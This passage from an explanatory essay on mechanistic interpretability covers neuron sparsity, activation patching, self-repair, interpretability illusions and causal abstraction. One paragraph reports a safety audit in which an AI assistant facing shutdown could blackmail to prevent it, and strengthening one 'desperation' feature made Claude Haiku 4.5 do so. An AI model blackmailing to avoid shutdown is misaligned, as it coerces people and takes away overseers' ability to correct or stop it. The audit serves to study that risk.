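- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
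- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much.

Potts was critical of the alternative too. His earlier *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. Hilton's figure contradicts Cammarata's less directly than it seems to, because someone can know what 90% of a machine's parts respond to and still understand very little of how they work together. Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

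### Measurements on neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion Goodfire published in November, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each token and layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. So these neurons have most of their effect on ordinary text when they are strongly active, and a description of a neuron can largely ignore its weak activity. The 2.9% is an average, however, and could hide large damage on a few tokens.

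The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a second test, which is more informative about causes, the researchers switched a neuron off and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Heap and colleagues could not have run this test on the readable features they found in random networks, because a random network predicts text so badly that removing any part of it does no measurable damage.

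Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activity into modes according to the circuits it takes part in. They find that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. Some neurons are still polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing.

All these sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

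| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The follow-up also qualifies the original figure. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before the neurons receive them. The group has not yet checked for this in Goodfire's model or tested the 90% estimate. Its results limit what "clean" can mean here, but they do not show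 that any neuron is hard to read.

A more direct argument about causes is based on what a neuron contributes to the output rather than on which inputs activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that fires on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Bible. Both times it makes the token "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

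Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that adding the output of chosen neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering result is better evidence that these neurons can be used as causes, because steering is an intervention.

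### Six neurons behind one kind of word

If single neurons are readable, one can look for groups of them that do a job together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what the jobs were. For ten million prompts, they scored each neuron by

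| a × ∂ log p / ∂a |

where a is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's likeliest next token. The slope shows how fast log p changes with a, so multiplying it by a gives a rough estimate of what removing the neuron would do. They then looked for neurons that kept scoring highly on the same prompts and tested the resulting groups on new prompts by setting activations to zero.

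One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the group, its most likely word is "crucial". The table gives results for 8,000 prompts that end in "an". The divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones and is zero if nothing changes. The last column shows the average change in the probability of the token that was originally most likely, which started at an average of 0.57.

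| What the researchers did in the six layers | Median divergence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Removed all neurons except four that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Kept only the six and those four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. The original six are therefore necessary for the prediction on most of these prompts. They are also sufficient in a limited sense, because they can produce the prediction without almost all of the other 86,000 neurons in their layers, as long as attention and the 26 other layers stay in place. Oddly, removing only the six disrupted the prediction more than removing them along with nearly everything else in those layers. Presumably some of the other neurons raise the probability of words such as "crucial", and the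 six normally outweigh them.

Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it resembles the lamp with two switches. An investigator who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, but each can still be a direct cause, as each switch can. A neuron's separate effect is therefore not a reliable measure of its importance, even when the neuron has a clear label.

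The search found thousands of groups of neurons for tasks such as closing brackets, copying a file name from earlier in the text, and multiplication. Some group of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers in 8.7%, and at least twelve in 3.3%. Even for prompts that count as explained, the explanation usually leaves out most of the computation. The other 89.7% of prompts may depend on larger groups or on groups the search missed.

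### What readable neurons would settle about causes

If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has a short, accurate description, an investigator who overwrites a neuron could state both what she changed and that the output changed. It would then be much easier to show that an altered activation represents "harmfulness" rather than something correlated with it. She would also not need a second network, which would have its own errors and an arbitrary dictionary size.

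Anyone who uses a description of a network to explain its response to a prompt has to know that the description holds for that prompt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that Goodfire's results depend on the texts it used, and asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to defeat the model's safeguards. This seems the most useful of the objections, because people most want a causal explanation when a model does something unexpected, and a description drawn from ordinary text is least reliable in those cases.

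Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't explain how they affect one another. They do so through the residual stream, which in Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 numbers per token for about 459,000 neurons to write to, so their outputs must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, both camps are partly right, and an investigator could read every neuron and still find it hard to trace how one affects another. The number of possible interactions is also large, since the biggest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, which makes about 41 billion pairs.

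Asking why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" shortens the list, since most of those neurons would do the same in either case. But a single neuron may still be too small a variable for the question. Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" probably wants to hear about the state, and there may be no single neuron that represents it. "The model had worked out Texas" and a list of neurons can both be true, just as income and the score are both causes of model A's refusal under different choices of variables. However, the program has no variable for the state, so a researcher has to propose one, say which neurons carry it, and show that changing them together has the effect that changing the state should have.

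## Changing a network's internal state to test a cause

When researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's "Texas" features with "California" ones, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This was a form of activation patching (also called an interchange intervention), in which an investigator replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and checks whether the output changes. In ablation, an older technique, the investigator removes part of the network instead, for example by setting its activation to zero. Most claims about which parts of a network caused an output are based on one of these techniques.

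### Two prompts and one replaced activation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
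3. Run it on the Louvre prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for other parts of the network.

Researchers usually measure the output with logits, the scores a model gives tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching the Louvre run raises the difference to 2, the patch has closed 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75%.

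In statistics, this is the indirect effect of the prompt through the activation:

IE = Y(x; A = a(x′)) − Y(x)

Here x is the prompt being run, x′ is the prompt that supplies the activation, a(x′) is the value of activation A on that prompt, and Y is the measured output. The total effect of changing the whole prompt is Y(x′) − Y(x). In the example, the indirect effect is 2 − (−4) = 6 and the total effect is 8.

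The second prompt supplies the contrast in the why-question. Comparing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the parts that handle the landmark. Taking activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead reveal where the model stores the language of the prompt, and comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would reveal what determines which fact it recalls. Patching a part that works identically on both prompts has no effect, even if the model needs that part to answer. Ablation has no such contrast. It removes everything an activation carries, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the landmark.

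### Removing a part and restoring it

An investigator can patch in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results even in a network with two units.

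Suppose both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Intervention | If the output is the larger unit | If the output is the smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, one unit set to 0 | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Clean run, both units set to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
| Corrupted run, one unit set to 1 | Rises to 1 | Stays at 0 |
| Corrupted run, both units set to 1 | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |

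When the output is the larger of the two units' values, removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the output. When the output is the smaller value, removing either unit is enough to eliminate it. The separate effects therefore add up to 0% of the output in the first network and 200% in the second. There is no general way to divide an effect among interacting parts, just as there was no single right way to divide a score between income and savings.

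With the larger unit, the clean output is overdetermined, like the lamp with two switches, while with the smaller unit, the corrupted output is overdetermined, because either unit at 0 produces it. An investigator who patches one part at a time will miss both units in one direction and find both in the other. She can't know beforehand which direction will work, so she has reason to try both.

A part can be sufficient to restore an answer even if other parts helped produce it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One part copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring only that neuron restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects what the earlier part did. For the same reason, restoring the model's last internal state always restores the answer, so this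 test gives no information about how the model reached it.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known use of these methods on a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On average, the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name was more likely than the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on this task. The figures need not conflict, since the 99.3% is based only on comparing the two names, and some other word may be more likely than either.

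Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit among the model's 144 attention heads. A head is part of an attention layer that moves information from some tokens to others. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly. This method replaces a head's contribution along one route and leaves its other routes unchanged. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and continued back towards the prompt.

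The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Two other heads lower the score of "Mary", perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes during training.

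To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside it with their averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. They also predicted that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favored the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John again instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is good evidence for the circuit because the researchers had worked it out from different kinds of sentences.

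The name mover heads had the largest direct effect on the answer, but removing all of them reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over their role. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the removal.

Because of these backups, the researchers also tested whether the circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the results. A complete circuit should match the model whichever of its heads are missing. The 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some. The circuit and the model stayed close for subsets chosen at random or by class, but a search for subsets that would drive them apart found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original 3.56. The circuit therefore describes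 the intact model fairly well on these sentences but poorly predicts what the model does when parts of it are missing.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, where the larger-unit pattern recurs on a bigger scale. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those MLPs destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 Small, but networks can develop them without it.

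McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's effect on the model's likeliest token in two ways. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers react. For the direct effect, they counted only what the layer adds straight to the logit:

DE = Y(x; A = a(x′), M = m(x)) − Y(x)

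M stands for everything after the layer, held at its original value m(x). For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since damage to a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

The later layers were compensating. When the researchers replaced one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the right answer than before. Some late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the likeliest token, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer had directly contributed 1.0 to the answer's logit, removing it would have lowered that logit by only about 0.3. After removals at layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was clearest, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Nearly all of this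 compensation came from the MLPs, so much of the apparent repair is weaker suppression of the likeliest token rather than other layers taking over the removed layer's role.

A small total effect is thus weak evidence that a part did nothing. Woodward's definition of a direct cause allows for this because it lets the investigator hold other variables fixed. If she freezes the later layers, the original layer's contribution reappears. To find a backup, she has to remove the original layer first.

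McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that contributed in the intact network or the one that compensates after its removal is responsible for the output. For a reply the model has actually given, the layer that contributed seems the better answer if the backup was inactive during that run. Similarly, the mains power a building's lights even if an emergency generator would have kept them on in a power cut. The case is different when both components are active at once. GPT-2 Small appears to have both inactive and active backups, since some were already copying names before researchers removed the name movers.

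### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no prompt would cause. Setting an activation to zero, called zero ablation, may do this because zero is not a special value in a network. If later parts of the network rely on an activation being around 5, setting it to zero disturbs them as well as deleting information. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, warns that zero ablation is outside the normal range by construction. Using the activation's average instead avoids only part of the problem, because an activation that is always either −1 or 1 may have an average of 0, a value it never takes.

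Activations copied from a real run are safer, but combined with the rest of the network's activations they can still form a state that no real run could produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example in which a model judges a film review and the two prompts differ in an adjective and a verb. In one layer of Pythia-410m, copying the activations at only those two words moved the answer 21.7% further than replacing the entire prompt did, so a mixture of two ordinary runs had a more extreme output than either run.

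Even if the altered part is given an unusual value, a change in the output shows that the network can respond to that part. It is much weaker evidence that the part had that effect when the network processed the original prompt. Shapley values raised a similar problem in the loan example, because computing them required running a network on combinations of income and savings that no customer had.

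### A direction that works through a dormant path

Patching only one direction in the activations, rather than a whole layer, can create a misleading effect even if every saved activation is ordinary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that outputs its own input x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = 2h₂ + h₃

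The signal runs through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit h₂ is connected to the output but dormant, because it is 0 on every input.

Suppose an investigator runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from x = 5. If she copies both h₁ and h₂, they become 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1. She could instead copy only their total and keep the gap between them fixed, as one could do with income and savings in model A. The total then rises from 1 to 5 while the gap stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network would give for x = 5. This happens because the patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂. Neither unit contributes to the output in an ordinary run, but the investigator might conclude from this result that their total carries the signal.

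Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the indirect-object task. They patched between sentences that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, trying to make the model choose the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search to look for the single direction that did this best. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which had no significant role in the earlier circuit analysis, and to the residual stream after that layer, which carries the position signal to the name movers. The table shows how much of the original logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

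| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP as a whole slightly helped the model give the right answer, yet changing its activation along one direction removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that has no connection to later layers. Removing that part should make no difference if the direction is a real causal path, so the loss of the effect is a warning sign. When they ran the same test on a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remained. This result refines the original circuit by identifying a single direction that carries the position signal.

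*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that good explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection has some merit for the tiny network. If its hidden units are described with different variables, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the real path and h₃ becomes part of a combination, as Makelov and colleagues point out. In the transformer, however, such a redescription would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the program.

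### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a remedy, which is to compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. Their argument starts from an approximation for small changes:

effect of direction d ≈ (d · Δ)(d · w)

Here d has length 1, Δ is the difference between the saved state and the original one, and w is the output's sensitivity to each number in the state. The dots mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The formula is exact in the tiny network. For h₁ and h₂, Δ = (4, 0) and w = (0, 2). Patching along the direction for their total, (0.71, 0.71), has an effect of 2.83 × 1.41 = 4. Patching along the direction for their gap, (0.71, −0.71), has an effect of −4. Patching both has no effect because the two effects cancel.

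For small changes, the effects of changing a network's state along each of its perpendicular directions add up to approximately the effect of changing the whole state. This approximation doesn't apply to the example with the larger and smaller units, because those units changed too much. When it does apply, changing one direction can have a larger effect than changing the whole state only if the other directions have an opposite combined effect on the output. A larger effect therefore doesn't show that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly.

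Much of the excess effect comes from the training goal, because distributed alignment search usually rewards a direction for having a larger effect. On film reviews, the direction it learned in the last internal state of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the results came close across fourteen models. By their standard, even the effect of the successful direction in the residual stream is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

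The comparison can miss a real cause if a layer contains two signals that normally cancel, because the whole state then has no effect. Makelov and colleagues considered this explanation for their MLP result but thought it unlikely, because such pairs of signals would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two parts that exchange information.

### Similar features with different effects

A part's label is also a poor guide to what changing the part will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active on the prompt "What is the color of grass?". Both respond to text about green and directly promote tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature feeds into later features for colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code of green and suppressed this feature,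 the model gave the code for blue.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to have this effect. On their scale, 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

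| Information about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Descriptions based on what activates a feature were barely better than guessing. Knowing which later features it affects helped only modestly. The researchers tested few groups and chose them because they were hard to tell apart, so ordinary labels are probably more informative than these results suggest. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

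The same problem arises in safety audits. In one test, an AI assistant about to be shut down could use blackmail to prevent it. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail when strengthened. Judging by their later connections, that feature was related to acting on desperation and the others only to discussing it. An auditor who picked a feature by its label could easily have concluded that desperation had no influence.

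### What a successful intervention licenses

A patch that changes how often a model refuses harmful requests shows an effect on the prompts tested, but Joshi and colleagues warn that it does not single out the mechanism of refusal. Steering has the same limit. If adding more of a direction makes a model refuse more often, researchers can use it to control refusal, but they have not shown that the model itself represents refusal with that direction. The direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may work equally well. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the direction work on other kinds of text and combine with the rest of the model's computation as a real variable would.

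They also place necessity on the highest of Pearl's three rungs, because it concerns what would have happened without a certain part. An investigator can rerun the prompt without that part, but she has to decide what to hold fixed. When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from the middle of their model, the loss was about 30% of the layer's direct contribution if later layers could react, and all of it if they could not. Both results are correct, so calling the layer "necessary" is incomplete without specifying which experiment is meant.

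In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the result concerns the papers' wording. The underlying findings may be sound.

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that any paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions under which its evidence supports only one answer, test at least one of them, and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For a circuit found by patching, the assumptions include that no other path produces the behaviour, that patching does not activate a path that is normally inactive, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour.

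Lin and Liu audited 30 papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. They selected the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the figure does not show how common the omission is. The two coders also worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper contains such a section. An earlier audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no such section, but it had only one coder. When the two coders judged how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on 57% of papers, which is low after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement).

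A paper can also follow good practice without a section listing its assumptions. Wang and colleagues had no such list, but they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. This is more informative than a list of untested assumptions. Lin and Liu's proposal seems most useful for dormant paths, which few researchers would have thought to check before Makelov and colleagues described them.

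### Statistical guarantees

Even a well-chosen intervention gives only an estimate when researchers test it on a sample of prompts. Researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the number looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, ranges that remain valid however often researchers check them and whenever they stop.

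For patching, the quantity to estimate is the average recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. In the Colosseum example, recovery is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75. If the number of prompts is fixed beforehand, a simple method based only on the range of possible scores needs about 740 prompts to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Asiaee's preferred method accounts for how much the scores vary and lets researchers check the results constantly. In the indirect-object task, it took 102 tests to establish that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90%, and 357 to establish that it recovers at least 95%. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all had estimated recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972.

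The guarantee applies only to the kind of intervention tested. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a simplified version that kept half of the units in one layer. The two agreed in 99% of tests when each of those units had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Anyone claiming that the simplified version is faithful therefore has to state how likely each unit's value was to be replaced.

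Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes estimates reliable but does not settle whether they identify the right cause. For example, the smallest indirect-object circuit contains just three heads, all name movers. Restoring them recovers an estimated 96.4% of the clean behaviour, yet Wang and colleagues found that removing the name movers reduces the behaviour by only 5%. The three heads are therefore nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, and testing more prompts would only make both numbers more precise. The recovery score also counts anything above 1 as 1, so it would hide a patch that moves the output further than the clean prompt does, which Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend checking for as a warning sign.

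## Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

Restoring three attention heads brings back nearly all of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name, but a list of heads is hard to follow as an explanation. Most people would prefer a description of the steps the model takes, such as finding the name that occurs twice and choosing the other one. Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to connect such a description to the parts of a network. Researchers write the steps as a small algorithm, treat the algorithm as a causal model, and check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for neural networks, presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's inner workings.

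### Alignments and swaps

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone proposes that it first computes P = x + y and then adds z. Testing this requires an alignment between the algorithm and the network. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm a group of network units and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. No unit belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none.

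The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the investigator gets the same result by two routes. She can intervene on the network, run it and translate its final state, or she can translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

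where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates states. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the equation guarantees only that the two models agree under matching interventions. Saying where in the network each variable sits also requires the grouping of units.

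The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, or swap, between two inputs. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, the source gives P = 9, and putting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The investigator then makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations of the units aligned with P from the source run into the base run. The algorithm gives an exact answer, so the network must also output 12 to match it.

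One pair of inputs is little evidence, and this pair is especially weak because each source number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. Replacing any two base numbers with their source counterparts therefore gives 12. Changing the source to 4, 5, 9 makes the test harder, as the table shows for three simple networks that all add correctly.

| What the units carry | Units swapped | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 5, 9 |
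|---|---|---|---|
| x + y, and z | x + y | 12 | 12 |
| x, y and z separately | x and y | 12 | 12 |
| x + z, and y | x + z | 12 | 15 |
| The algorithm's prediction | P | 12 | 12 |

Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. If all inputs are digits from 0 to 9, the network that carries x + z gets every sum right, so ordinary testing would never reveal that it does not follow the proposed steps. But its interchange accuracy is only 6.7%, and swapping other units instead would raise this to at most 10%.

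Developers can also train a network to match the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab describes interchange intervention training, which uses the results of swaps as extra training examples and the algorithm's outputs as the right answers. This may be useful for a model that has to follow certain steps for safety or fairness, but it cannot explain a model that already exists.

The network that carries x, y and z separately passes the test even though none of its units holds x + y. The same network would also match an algorithm that first computes y + z. The investigator would have to swap only the unit that carries x to find out that P has separate ingredients in this network.

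### Distributed alignment search

In a language model, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers have to look for directions in the activations. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns these directions as follows:

1. The investigator picks an algorithm, one of its variables, and a place in the network, such as one layer at one token.
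2. She runs the base and source inputs and describes the activations at that place in new coordinates, using a rotation R. The total and the gap were new coordinates of this kind for income and savings.
3. She replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network finish.
4. A training program adjusts R to make the algorithm's predicted answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
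5. After many pairs, she measures interchange accuracy on pairs that the program has not used.

The method found perfect alignments in small networks for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". The activations for entailment could be split further into parts that represented the individual words, much like the separate units for x and y, but the activations for equality could not. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore does not always show whether a network stores a variable or only the values from which it could be computed.

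*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This version also learns how many coordinates to swap. The prompt gave Alpaca a lower and an upper limit, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and asked it to say yes only if a given price was between them. The researchers proposed four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The last column shows roughly what a random rotation achieves.

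| Algorithm | What the swapped variables hold | Interchange accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

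Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly without swaps, so the first two algorithms did about as well as one could expect. Interchange accuracy can exceed ordinary accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. The swapped coordinates for each variable took up only 5–10% of the available space.

The transfer tests are the strongest part of the evidence. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 and then used it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Interchange accuracy was 0.94 with the old limits and 0.95 with the new ones. In other tests, it stayed at 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, interchange accuracy was 0.71, which suggests that the model follows much the same steps when it fails.

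They also tried the method on an untrained network of the same design. Accuracy was at most 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% on all the transfer tests.

The result is good evidence that Alpaca checked the price against the limits, though the researchers could compare only the algorithms they had thought of. Alpaca is now an old and small model, and the task was very simple. Researchers have since paid more attention to how much such a match proves.

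### When the map does the work

A rotation is a restriction that the definition of causal abstraction does not require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They call the function that produces the new coordinates an alignment map, and they allowed any map that can be reversed. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network, given five assumptions:

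- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The sum example shows roughly why. No other input produces the same activations as 1, 2, 3, so those activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute x + y from them, even if the network never adds those two numbers. After the swap, the map has to turn P = 9 and z = 3 back into activations, and it can produce ones that make the network output 12. The network then matches the algorithm according to the definition, although the map does the addition.

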